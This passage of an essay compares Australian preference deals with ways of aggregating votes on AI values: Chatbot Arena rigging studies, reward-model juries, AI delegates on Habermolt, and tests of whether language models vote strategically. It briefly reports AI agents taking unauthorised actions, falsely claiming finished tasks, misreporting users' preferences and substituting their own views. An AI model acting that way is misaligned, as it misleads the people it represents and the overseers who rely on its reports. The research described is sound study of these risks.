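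*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports that adding nine well-chosen votes to a sample of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change which model came first. The leading models must have been almost level, like the two candidates separated by 14 votes in Western Australia in 2013. Unlike an election, which has to fill the seat, a ranking can report a tie. In the paper's tests across several datasets, putting a model ahead by more than the margin of error took on average 13 times as many changes. Random changes barely affected the order.

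All three studies simulated the cheating using past votes, so they are not evidence that any company has rigged the live ranking. A company caught rigging it would face a scandal. Testing many private variants was much less risky because the rules allowed it, just as Australian law allowed preference deals.

### What Arena changed

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that the company strengthened two filters in July 2025. One limits how often the same prompt can count and removes around 10 per cent of votes. The other removes conversations in which visitors try to find out which model they are talking to, which account for less than 4 per cent. In September Arena began discarding votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. Min and colleagues, who had warned the operators about vote rigging a year earlier, had tested a similar defence.

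In January 2026 Arena started applying its filters more consistently to all votes, and the rankings hardly changed. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how much dishonest votes missed by the filters affect the rankings.

Since May 2026 Arena has also counted votes from people who came to the site to chat with a particular model. It turns about a tenth of these chats into contests between two randomly chosen models. The extra votes should dilute any rigged ones. But in these votes people favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now corrects the scores for both biases.

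Companies can still test several private variants and see the results before anyone else, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. If they later release a model they tested this way, Arena marks its score as "preliminary" until it has collected enough new votes. Suppose the lucky score of 1,220 in the example above came from 2,000 votes. Another 2,000 votes would lower the combined score to about 1,210 on average, and 16,000 more would lower it to about 1,202. The company may still benefit from the high score at launch, when people are probably paying most attention.

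Arena also has a rule that addresses the confusion over Llama 4. A company that wants a public score shortly before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the entry if the released model is different. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the company cannot stop the test or prevent Arena from publishing the score.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every private variant's score permanently and setting a public limit on variants, such as three at a time per company. Arena has done neither, though it did adopt another of their suggestions, a public list of the models it has retired.

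### How people regard the ranking in late 2026

Despite the criticism, every major AI lab uses the ranking, according to Constantin, who also reports that Arena's revenue has reached $100 million a year. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October. The revenue comes from selling AI labs and other businesses detailed analysis of how models perform, so Arena earns money from companies it ranks. It therefore has a reason to keep them happy, but also to protect the ranking's reputation, since few would pay for results that nobody believed.

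Even without cheating, what the votes measure is debatable. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical work, argues that such rankings show how persuasive typical users find a model's answers to typical questions, rather than how well the model handles long and important tasks. The criticism is at least partly fair, because visitors can't easily check a confident answer if they don't already know the right one.

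Arena no longer relies only on votes. In June 2026 it launched a ranking of AI agents that also uses signs such as whether people download the files an agent makes or have to correct it. In October it added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as taking unauthorised actions or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The index comes closer to measuring a model's values than the original ranking does, but Arena decides which failures to count without a vote by visitors.

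## Delegates that vote or bargain on people's behalf

Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast their own votes, but nobody has time to vote on every answer a chatbot gives, so some researchers want a trained model to rank the options on each person's behalf. Like a group voting ticket, this delegates the ranking, so it matters how the model ranks the options and whether the person would notice a mistake.

### Juries of reward models

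*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a system with three stages. In the first, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a separate reward model to each person's choices. To make this efficient, all the reward models share a small set of scoring functions, each of which measures one way in which answers differ. Each person's reward model is then a list of weights, one for each function. Earlier research suggests that ten comparisons may be enough to estimate a person's weights.

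The demonstration uses six dimensions from a psychological questionnaire about morality, and every answer has a rating on each. To get a person's score for an answer, multiply each rating by that person's weight and add up the results. One answer to the question "Should blasphemy be punishable by law?" says yes, because blasphemy defiles the whole country and insults God. This is how two typical simulated people would score it:

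| Dimension | Answer's rating | Weight for a 16th-century traditionalist | Weight for a 21st-century progressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Equality | 0 | −1.0 | 1.2 |
| Proportionality (reward according to merit) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Loyalty | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Authority | 1 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Purity | 2 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Score | | 3.9 | −2.6 |

Another answer is no, because words don't injure anyone. The traditionalist's reward model gives it −1.7 and the progressive's gives it 3.0, so the two models rank the two answers in opposite orders.

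The second stage happens whenever someone asks the chatbot a question. The chatbot writes several answers, and the system picks some of the reward models as a jury. Each juror ranks the answers, and a voting rule chooses the one the user sees. Freedman prefers instant runoff (STV with one seat) because it resists distortion by the near-identical answers that language models tend to produce.

In the third stage, the developer keeps the jury up to date by asking new people to compare answers to some of the original questions. The scoring functions stay the same, so the developer only has to estimate the new people's weights. Older jurors can retire after a fixed number of rounds. Freedman proves that if the population's values shift by at most δ between rounds and the jury covers the last ω rounds, the delay adds at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the jury's error, or 2δ for a jury that covers five rounds.

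Freedman ran the tests on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, choosing typical weights for each period by hand. The fitted reward models ordered pairs of answers correctly 91, 86 and 90 per cent of the time respectively. Juries of 30 then voted on ten answers to each of three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman repeated each vote with 200 random juries and counted the ballots under four voting rules.

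In seven of nine cases, juries from a single century usually chose the same answer whatever the voting rule. Juries that mixed the centuries did so on only one of the three questions. On gender equality and marriage, instant runoff and plurality (where the answer ranked first most often wins) most often chose the 16th-century juries' favourite answer, while the Borda count and Copeland's rule most often chose the 20th-century juries' favourite. The choice of jurors also affected the result. On marriage, the most common winner under instant runoff won in only 41 per cent of the mixed juries.

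A juror's ranking is computed mechanically from one person's comparisons of answers, so no official can promise its lower preferences to someone else. The person who made the comparisons could still misreport them, but this would produce only one dishonest ballot. A juror who exaggerated, like the rater who pretended to love tables, would not outweigh ten others, because every ballot counts equally, however strong the preferences behind it.

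The developer has much more influence than any juror because it chooses the scoring functions, the jurors and the voting rule. Its chatbot also writes the answers, and the voting rule can only choose among those. Freedman warns that if developers make these choices without enough openness or public input, "the appearance of democratic legitimacy could mask unrepresentative outcomes".

The rankings also contain mistakes. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so a reward model that is right 86 per cent of the time puts about six pairs in the wrong order. Real people would probably be harder to model, because the simulated ones judged everything on those six dimensions. An auditor could trace how each juror ranked the answers and how the rule picked the winner. But the design has no step in which people approve the rankings made for them, and with a busy chatbot they would have to do so thousands of times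 a day.

### Whether people check their delegates

The public website Habermolt gives some idea of how often people would check. Each user has an AI agent that interviews them and keeps notes on their views (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026, *Habermolt*). At regular intervals, the agent joins discussions on the site without asking the user. It writes an opinion for them, ranks the statements that other agents have proposed for everyone to adopt, and sometimes proposes one itself. The site chooses a winner by the Schulze method, which compares each pair of options by majority vote.

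Users can read and change everything their agents write, and a weekly email points them to the action most likely to misrepresent them. But only eight of 91 users with opinions on the site had ever revised one. Most Victorian voters likewise used the tickets, although they could easily have avoided them.

The other 83 users may have been satisfied, but the opinions give some reason to doubt it. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions varied more when the agent had first interviewed the user about the topic, but there were only 33 such opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view of a topic sometimes replaces the user's. Longer notes about the user didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

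Some positions in a ranking don't come from the agent. When someone proposes a new statement, the site inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking, where it stays until the agent moves it. Low and colleagues call this "an unbiased starting position", but it can decide the result. Suppose three agents each rank a different one of three statements first, and the site then places a fourth statement second on all three ballots. The fourth beats each of the others by two votes to one, so it wins before any agent has considered it.

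### AI models as strategic voters

A delegate that knows its user's views might still misreport them to get a better result. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether language models can do this. The model plays one of five voters. It receives that voter's true ranking of three, four or five options, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order, and returns a ballot. A program tries every ballot the model could have cast, at most 120, to find out whether any false ranking would have given the voter a better result than the true one, and which would have given the best result.

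The test has 600 elections, and in half of them the voter can gain by lying. It covers plurality, the Borda count, instant runoff, Copeland's rule and approval voting, in which voters name every option they find acceptable. The instructions come in four versions, in which the model is asked for an honest ballot, told to get the best result it can, reminded that honest voting matters, or addressed as an expert in voting theory.

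The design includes four models, but the paper doesn't name them or report any results for them. It gives only some figures for comparison. In elections where a voter could gain by lying, an honest voter never gains, a perfect strategist always does, and a voter who fills in a valid ballot at random gains 22 per cent of the time. A model would have to do clearly better than random to show any skill.

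The random voter's success rate ranges from 13 per cent under the Borda count to 30 per cent under instant runoff. The test includes the same number of manipulable elections for every rule, however rare such elections are under that rule, so the higher rate doesn't mean that instant runoff is easier to manipulate in practice. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an earlier study of more than 100,000 neural networks that voted with limited information. It found the Borda count comparatively easy to manipulate and instant runoff comparatively hard.

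Ability is probably not the main obstacle. With so few voters and options, a short program can find the best lie, and current AI agents can write and run one. It is less clear whether they would lie without being told to. Research on matching, which assigns people to jobs or school places according to their rankings, offers some evidence. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) found that under two such procedures, models acting for participants ranked honestly much more often than people had in comparable experiments. But the models' honesty didn't closely follow the incentives, since a procedure under which lying never helps didn't always produce more honesty than one under which it sometimes does.

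Delegates can also misreport by accident. *Generative AI voting* (2026) used language models to imitate more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections. People most want help with long rankings, but the models' choices were less consistent when the ballot was a complex ranking than in simple elections. Proportional counting methods made the results fairer despite the errors.

If delegates did vote strategically, they could share information to forecast the totals closely and then organise just enough people, which was difficult for Q's supporters in the invented election. Delegates built on the same model might even arrive at the same plan separately, though they would then risk all acting on it at once.

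### The moral parliament

Philosophers have also imagined voting delegates as a way for a person to decide what to do when unsure which moral theory is right. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) develop this idea, which they credit to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the person does what they decide.

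In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She gives 40 per cent of her confidence to the view that only human welfare matters, which favours the pork pie because she would enjoy it most. Another 30 per cent goes to a view that counts the welfare of pigs but not clams and favours linguine with clams. A view that counts the welfare of all animals has 10 per cent and favours lentil curry, and a ban on eating pork has 20 per cent and allows the linguine or the curry. The view she finds most likely favours the pie, but she is 60 per cent sure that eating it is wrong. The linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50 per cent. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry, which is few delegates' first choice but is strongly opposed by none.

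The voting rule is meant to encourage such compromises by stopping a majority from always getting its way while ignoring everyone else. After the bargaining, each delegate votes for one option, and a lottery gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. Suppose 60 delegates want A and 40 want B. Each side values its own favourite at 10 and the other side's at 0, and both value a compromise, C, at 8. If the option with the most votes won, the 60 would choose A, and the other 40 would have nothing to offer them. With the lottery, if each side voted for its favourite, the larger side would get 6 on average and the smaller side 4, so both do better by agreeing on C.

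Delegates may also trade votes between decisions. Newberry and Ord see this as a merit because each theory's delegates can use their influence on the decisions that matter most under that theory. If a theory gives little importance to Kira's dinner and a great deal to her career, its delegates could give way on dinner in return for support on her career. Nobody has to compare how much a decision matters under different theories, which philosophers have found very hard. A theory also can't gain power by treating every decision as a catastrophe, because its number of delegates is fixed.

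The lottery might sometimes pick an option that hardly anyone supports. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain believing that a lottery will decide, though the option with the most votes actually wins. They suggest a similar stipulation could deal with delegates who misreport their preferences. Stipulating beliefs is possible only because these delegates are imaginary, and real ones would eventually notice that the largest group always won.

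They also admit that a parliament may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it makes small decisions one at a time, the delegates can't trade votes across decisions and may make a series of choices that ranks lower than some other series under every theory. Making all of life's decisions together would solve that, but nobody could work out the result.

### The paradox of vote trading

Legislators have traded votes for centuries. Americans call this logrolling, a term that *Logrolling* (Miller, 1999) traces to frontier neighbours who helped one another move heavy logs. The usual defence resembles the one for the moral parliament. A project that brings large benefits to one district and small costs to the others may be well worth building, but it would never win a majority without traded votes.

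But a trade also affects people who aren't part of it. *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Riker and Brams, 1973) argued that occasional trading is probably good for society, but that when everyone trades, everyone can end up worse off. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) presents Riker and Brams's example, in which three legislators vote on six proposals. The table shows what each legislator gains or loses if a proposal passes. If it fails, no one gains or loses anything.

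| Legislator | X | Y | W | Z | T | V | Total if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

Without trading, every proposal passes by two votes to one, and each legislator gains 2. But legislator 2 badly wants to stop Y, and legislator 3 badly wants to stop X. Legislator 2 agrees to vote against X if legislator 3 votes against Y, and both proposals fail. Each of them loses a benefit of 2 but avoids a cost of 4. The other pairs then make similar trades.

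| After this trade | Legislator 1 | Legislator 2 | Legislator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 stop X and Y | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 stop W and Z | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| 1 and 3 stop T and V | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trade leaves both traders 2 better off and the third legislator 6 worse off. Everyone takes part in two trades and is left out of one, so everyone ends up 2 worse off overall. Refusing to trade wouldn't have protected anybody, because the other two could still have traded. Miller compares this to the American tariff of 1930, where each legislator had good reason to get another favour added to the bill, although all might have been better off if the process had never begun.

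The main reply is that these legislators trade only in pairs. All three together could hand back the votes and return to 2 each. Casella and Macé report a 2019 proof, by Casella and Thomas Palfrey, that if groups of any size can trade, some sequence of trades always reaches a point where nobody wants to trade further. At that point, no other result would be better for everyone.

The reply is weak because the proof shows only that such a sequence exists. Traders may follow a different one and keep returning to the same outcomes. The end point can also be very unfair. Suppose that after stopping X and Y, legislators 2 and 3 trade again and stop W and V. They now have 5 each and no reason to continue, while legislator 1 has −8. No other result is better for all three, so this outcome passes the test in the proof.

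The lottery in the moral parliament would reduce the harm but not prevent it. In the same example, each trade would lower a proposal's chance of passing from two thirds to one third instead of defeating it outright. After all three trades, each legislator's average gain would fall from 1.33 to 0.67. If all three bargained together, they could agree to vote for every proposal and gain 2 each, provided that no pair then made a separate deal.

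Casella and Macé conclude from their survey of the research that vote trading is typically inefficient. They find more promise in letting each voter move votes from one decision to another, for example by casting two votes on a question they care about and none on the next. People can then show how much they care without finding someone to trade with.

### What ties a delegate to a person's views

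*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes two ways of representing someone. A delegate votes as the person would have voted, while a trustee does what seems best for the person, even if the person would have chosen differently. Researchers mostly judge AI representatives as delegates, by comparing their choices with people's own.

Freedman's jurors are delegates in this strict sense. Anyone with a juror's weights and the answers' ratings can work out the same ballot. Delegates in the moral parliament have more freedom, because they can vote against their theory on one question to gain something on another. But the theory's position on both questions is known, so an observer could check whether the trade was worthwhile.

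Under a group voting ticket, voters who marked a party's box told it only that they liked it best, and its officials could rank all the other candidates in whatever order helped the party. The party was therefore neither a delegate nor a trustee. The Wilderness Party's ranking in 1999, for example, depended on what other parties had offered, so nobody could have worked it out from the opinions of the party's voters.

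Habermolt's agents have no deals to honour, but they become more like a group voting ticket whenever their notes don't cover a topic and the model fills the gap. An agent that also bargained would need to know what its user thought about every question it traded, and how much the user cared about each. Even that wouldn't guarantee a good result, because in the example with six proposals, all three legislators lost even though every trade served both traders exactly as they wished.

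## Which conditions for preference deals are present in votes on AI values

Six conditions made the Australian deals worthwhile:

- Someone other than the voter completed the ranking.
- Pooled votes could reach the threshold for a seat.
- New groups could enter cheaply.
- Organisers knew the counting rule and could predict much of what other people's ballots would do.
- A seat in parliament was worth months of work.
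- Elections recurred, and brokers carried contacts and methods from one to the next.

Some conditions mattered more than others. For example, the deals of 1984 and 2004 did not depend on cheap entry, but every deal relied on a party's power to complete its voters' rankings.

### Four settings compared

| Condition | Public votes on principles | Ratings used in training | Chatbot Arena | Delegates |
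|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others complete the ranking | Absent: people vote for themselves | Partly present: the reward model scores answers nobody compared | Absent: visitors vote for themselves | Present: this is their purpose |
| Pooled votes can reach a threshold | Partly present: there is a cut-off, but votes don't transfer | Absent: no cut-off, no transfers | Absent: models can't pass on their wins | Partly present: instant runoff transfers votes, but a single winner needs half |
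| Cheap entry for new groups | Partly present: anyone taking part can add statements, but organisers choose who takes part | Partly present: companies hire raters, but some also use feedback from any user | Present: companies can enter several variants, and anyone can vote | Partly present: Habermolt is open, but a developer would choose a jury |
| Rule and other votes known in advance | Partly present: the Polis formula is public, but votes are hard to predict | Absent: raters rarely know either | Present: the formula and current scores are public | Partly present: the rule is known, but each question brings new options |
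| Prize worth organising for | Absent: no company promised to adopt the result | Partly present: ratings shape a product, but one rater gains little | Present: a high rank attracts investment | Absent so far: only experiments and a small website |
| Repeated rounds with brokers | Absent: separate exercises, no brokers | Partly present: rounds repeat, but no known brokers | Partly present: voting never stops, but no known brokers | Partly present: agents meet regularly but don't bargain |

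Companies care a great deal about their Chatbot Arena rank, but they have no votes to trade, so they tested many model variants instead. Delegates, by contrast, already complete long rankings for people, but hardly anyone has a reason to influence them. Preference deals would become much more likely if delegates decided something as valuable as an Arena rank.

A place on a chatbot's list of recommended degrees could be such a prize. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that helps school students choose a degree. Eight universities and colleges are among those with a say in how it answers, and each wants its own courses to feature prominently. In the paper's example, the chatbot lists the top three degrees.

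Suppose, going beyond their example, that the eight institutions filled those three places by STV, with one ballot each. The quota would be floor(8 / 4) + 1 = 3. Any three institutions could then form a small version of the Minor Party Alliance by ranking one another above the other five. Together they would be certain of a place, but they couldn't be sure which of them would get it.

The threshold entry for delegates therefore depends on how many options win. With 30 jurors and one winning answer, the quota is 16, and a network would need the lower preferences of more than half the jury. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could instead list several winning answers, so that people see a range of views. With three winners, the quota falls to eight. The lower quota gives minorities more influence but also makes a smaller network worth organising.

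An ordinary reward model pools everyone's choices and extends them mechanically, so nobody controls a particular group's unstated preferences or can promise them to somebody else. The first row therefore doesn't mark reward models as "present", although one could argue for it because most of their scores concern answers that no rater saw.

Arena's fourth condition counts as "present", although some might also dispute this because voters don't see the models' names until they have voted. Researchers found ways to recognise the models, and the current scores are public. Australian organisers, by contrast, had to guess how many first preferences each party would get.

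### Differences from an election

The organisers of the public votes on principles mostly chose who took part, whereas micro-parties decide for themselves to stand for election. In Anthropic's exercise, for example, nobody could enrol twenty allied organisations.

Another difference is that only one person can hold a Senate seat, so Helen Kroger lost when Ricky Muir won. A list of 75 principles can include many people's ideas, and an editor can merge two of them or soften the wording, so people have less reason to fight over each one. This is less true of contested questions, such as whether individual liberty should come before collective welfare, where one side's principle may exclude the other's. A score can't be shared out in this way at all, and only one model can rank first.

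Finally, the company can ignore the result. A campaign that won every vote in OpenAI's exercise would still have needed approval from the company's reviewers.

All three differences could disappear if such votes became binding and open to everyone. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a process that would come fairly close to this. She wants AI companies to use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. People would then revise the draft in online discussions, and local, national and finally global citizens' assemblies could ratify or replace it.

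Landemore does not expect the result to be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but also suggests that those who refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. Those losses would give people a reason to contest the result's wording. Entry would also be easy, since anyone with an account could answer, and some people have several accounts.

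Campaigns could hand out suggested answers, much as Australian parties hand out how-to-vote cards. But they couldn't promise users' lower preferences to each other unless the platforms let an AI agent answer for users. A company might be tempted to allow this, because many users would never answer themselves.

The step from answers to draft would be hard to predict, which would hinder both an organiser and anyone trying to check the result. Landemore calls this the "black box" problem and suggests having several models debate, which would leave a record of the positions considered and dropped. She also cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of the 88 countries surveyed. Models could therefore distort the public's answers even without a campaign.

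### Asking people for more preferences, or publishing the delegate's

Australia's most successful remedy was to let voters rank the parties themselves. This ended preference harvesting in the Senate, but caused a few per cent of votes to exhaust. Most Senate voters numbered as many boxes as the ballot paper asked for, so people will probably rank half a dozen principles if a survey asks them to.

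Nobody can rank the possible answers to every question a chatbot receives, so this remedy can't replace delegates entirely, but it could limit them. When a delegate's notes don't cover a topic, the delegate could leave those options unranked and let the ballot exhaust instead of guessing. People who had told their delegates little would lose influence, but that influence would otherwise go to the model's own opinions or to whoever could shape those opinions.

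Conitzer and colleagues also mention liquid democracy, in which people pass their right to give feedback to someone they trust, who may pass it on again. A popular representative would then hold a block of votes, as a party did under group voting tickets. Followers could take their votes back if they disliked a deal, but they would have to know about it first.

Publishing the delegated rankings is easier, but it did little for voters in Australia, where the Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters found that very few people examined the tickets. An AI system can at least show each person only the ranking made for them, but Habermolt already does this and few of its users change anything.

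Publication is more useful to journalists and researchers. Green could trace the sources of Malcolm Jones's votes in New South Wales because the tickets and ballot data were available. Publication has greater drawbacks with AI delegates, because one person's rankings of answers about religion or sex reveal much more than a party's ticket does. If everyone could see the rankings before the vote, organisers would also know how much support they needed to win. Officials could avoid most of these problems by publishing the rankings after the count, with names removed.

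### Random selection

A campaign that can register parties or open accounts still can't make a fair lottery choose its supporters. Suppose 10,000 of a city's million residents support a campaign. If they all take part in an open online vote and only 10,000 other people do, the supporters have half the votes. If the city instead invites 20,000 residents at random, only about 200 of them will be supporters.

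However, people can decline an invitation. If half the invited supporters accept but only 5 per cent of the other invitees do, there will be 100 supporters among 1,090 volunteers. A randomly chosen panel of 100 would then include about nine supporters, which is nine times their share of the population but far below half.

Real assemblies choose their members from volunteers, according to *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026). "Sortition" means choosing people by lot. Organisers invite a large random sample, and then a program draws the panel from those who accept, subject to quotas for traits such as age, sex and education. For a 2024 assembly on fraudulent online advertisements made with AI, Taiwan texted 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people, according to Audrey Tang, the country's cyber ambassador.

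Quotas make the panel look more like the public, but they also give volunteers a reason to lie. Suppose 1,000 volunteers compete for 100 places, ten of which are reserved for people who left school early. If only 20 of the volunteers left school early, each of them has a 50 per cent chance of a place, while everyone else has about a 9 per cent chance. Someone who falsely claims to have left school early raises their chance to 48 per cent. If 30 members of a campaign make the same false claim, they can expect to take six of the ten places.

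*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports anecdotes from organisers about people who misstated their traits, usually by claiming to belong to a more marginalised group and especially when the claim was hard to check. Organisers could limit quotas to traits they can verify, but they would then have less control over how representative the panel is.

How much volunteers can gain by lying also depends on how the panel is drawn. De Azevedo and Gölz cite earlier research on two methods under which liars can raise their chance of selection to almost 100 per cent as the pool of volunteers grows. One of these methods, Leximin, makes the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible. De Azevedo and Gölz instead give every panel that meets the quotas an equal chance. They proved that, under certain assumptions, no other method limits the gain from lying better.

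Giving every panel an equal chance also leaves organisers nothing to decide except the quotas, and makes it hard to guess whom to bribe. However, it makes volunteers' chances of being chosen less equal. In a typical lottery among the 47 compared, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had a 0.8 per cent chance, against 5.2 per cent under Leximin. The program for drawing panels this way also failed to produce one in time for eight of 86 real lotteries, mostly large ones with many quotas.

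The lottery no longer protects members from deals once their names are known. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 representative Americans who would serve for two years and choose three constitutions for AI models. They would have plenty of time to trade votes, and lobbyists would know whom to approach. The members would not draft the constitutions, and AI companies would supply some of the candidates. A company could submit several similar versions, as companies do on Arena. A shorter term would leave less time for deals, but also for learning the subject.

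As a further safeguard, members of Taiwan's assembly sat at tables of ten, and an idea went forward only if its supporter convinced the other nine. An organised minority would find it hard to push an idea through, but could more easily block other people's ideas, as a small opinion group can on Polis. If 5 per cent of members belonged to such a minority and sat at random, about 40 per cent of tables would include at least one of them.

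### Landemore's case for a citizens' assembly

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Tang argued for a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Several heads of AI companies had just agreed that development should slow down. Landemore and Tang doubted that it would, because neither the companies nor the American and Chinese governments could trust their rivals to slow down too.

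Landemore and Tang compare the situation to the "stag hunt", a problem from game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but each can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal. Everyone prefers the stag, and a hunter leaves only after he stops trusting the others to stay. Similarly, a company might prefer a shared slowdown to a race but keep racing because it expects the others to. The hunters need assurance, which Landemore and Tang say requires a way to check what the others are doing and a witness whom everyone believes.

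Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators access to their systems. Landemore and Tang reply that evaluators can't reassure a competitor or a foreign government if the companies engage them and define the risk limits for them to apply.

If a company recruits the participants in a vote on AI values, removes some of their statements and counts the votes, someone who already distrusts it has no strong reason to believe the result, even if the company did everything honestly. An independent assembly would give that person more reason to believe the result, if its organisers were independent too.

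Organisers of assemblies have a lot of power. In *Politics Without Politicians*, Landemore told Chwalisz about a former member of the French assembly on end-of-life care, who recalled that citizens had had little control over the agenda or the choice of experts. The citizens could have written the report themselves, but they left it to the facilitators because they didn't trust one another. In Connecticut, where Landemore was helping to run an assembly on property taxes, the 17 members of the organising committee planned to give up their votes partway through and let the citizens choose the remaining experts and plan their own time.

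An assembly also needs some power over the outcome. Landemore says purely advisory assemblies are "too weak, prone to capture" and can give people the illusion of influence. Real power would give lobbyists more reason to court the members, though the same is true of any body with power.

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* recommends assemblies for questions about what a society values and how much risk it will accept, where slow deliberation is an advantage. They are poorly suited to technical emergencies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues more broadly that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on random selection and deliberation and should pay more attention to lasting groups of citizens. This seems relevant to enforcement, because someone has to check whether a company kept its promises after an assembly disbands,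 and parties, unions and campaign groups are still around to do that.

### Entry rules and medians

Lesslie and Gregory, leaders of the reform group Electoral Reform Australia, saw little value in stricter party registration. They wrote in *JSCEM interim report on Inquiry into 2013 election* that only one of the parliamentary committee's six recommendations had any merit in dealing with tiny parties' wins: abolishing the tickets, which they called "the root cause of micro parties". The 2016 election supports their view fairly well, since the harvesting ended before registration became stricter. Higher membership requirements would mainly have kept out small parties with real supporters but little money.

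Entry rules matter more where the advantage comes entirely from having extra entrants. On Arena, a public limit on how many private variants a company can test would remove much of the advantage of testing many, but it would also make it harder for companies to find their best model.

Open votes on values need a different entry rule because one person can pose as many voters. Conitzer and colleagues mention false-name-proofness, the property that nobody can gain by taking part under several accounts. This property matters for internet votes but not for a show of hands in a room. The practical alternative is to check everyone's identity, but that would deter some honest people, especially if the questions were about politics or religion and they didn't trust the company with their names.

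Taking the median stops one person from gaining by exaggerating, and it has almost no drawbacks when the answers are numbers. Bachmann and colleagues suggest using medians to set the standards a system must meet before anyone may use it, such as the most bias allowed in a program that sorts job applications.

But someone also has to choose what to measure, and Bachmann and colleagues know of no established method for choosing measures and limits together. A group that couldn't move the limit might instead get an easily satisfied measure adopted. Medians also can't be used to choose between two wordings of a principle, and they may not reflect something that matters a great deal to a minority. They offer no protection against a campaign whose supporters make up more than half of the voters, so they work best alongside some control over who takes part.

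### Human review and the company's discretion

Human review can catch results that no formula would. If a campaign got a harmful principle through a public vote, OpenAI's reviewers could reject it. Review takes expertise and time, but its greater drawback is the power it gives reviewers, because a company that can reject any result it dislikes doesn't need preference deals to influence the outcome.

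This objection is strong. Austin (2026) complains in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a few executives and officials are making high-stakes decisions about AI without political accountability. Bachmann and colleagues exclude the company from the stakeholders in their model of collective control because it decides how everyone else's preferences affect the system. They also point out that a system can treat all stakeholders equally by ignoring all of them.

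A company can steer the result even if it never rejects anything. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Under the Borda count, C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Under instant runoff, C has the fewest first preferences and is eliminated, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the rule drops the narrowest of these victories, A's over B, and B wins. A company that chose the rule after seeing the ballots could pick any of the three winners and truthfully say that the public had voted for it.

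Bachmann and colleagues also want people to decide democratically on questions such as how much weight each group should get, perhaps through a council with expert advisers. Somebody would have to choose the council, but that choice is easier to make in public than a long series of small editorial decisions inside a company.

A company could also give up some of its discretion before the vote by fixing the aggregation rule and the grounds for removing statements, and by agreeing to let outsiders count the votes and to publish its reasons whenever it departs from the result. If reviewers could only accept a proposal or send it back, they would have less room to rewrite it. They might still reject everything they disliked, but people could see how often they did so.

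Announcing the counting rule beforehand would help anyone who wanted to game a vote on AI values. But preference harvesting in the Senate ended once parties could no longer fill in voters' rankings, even though the counting rule was public throughout.
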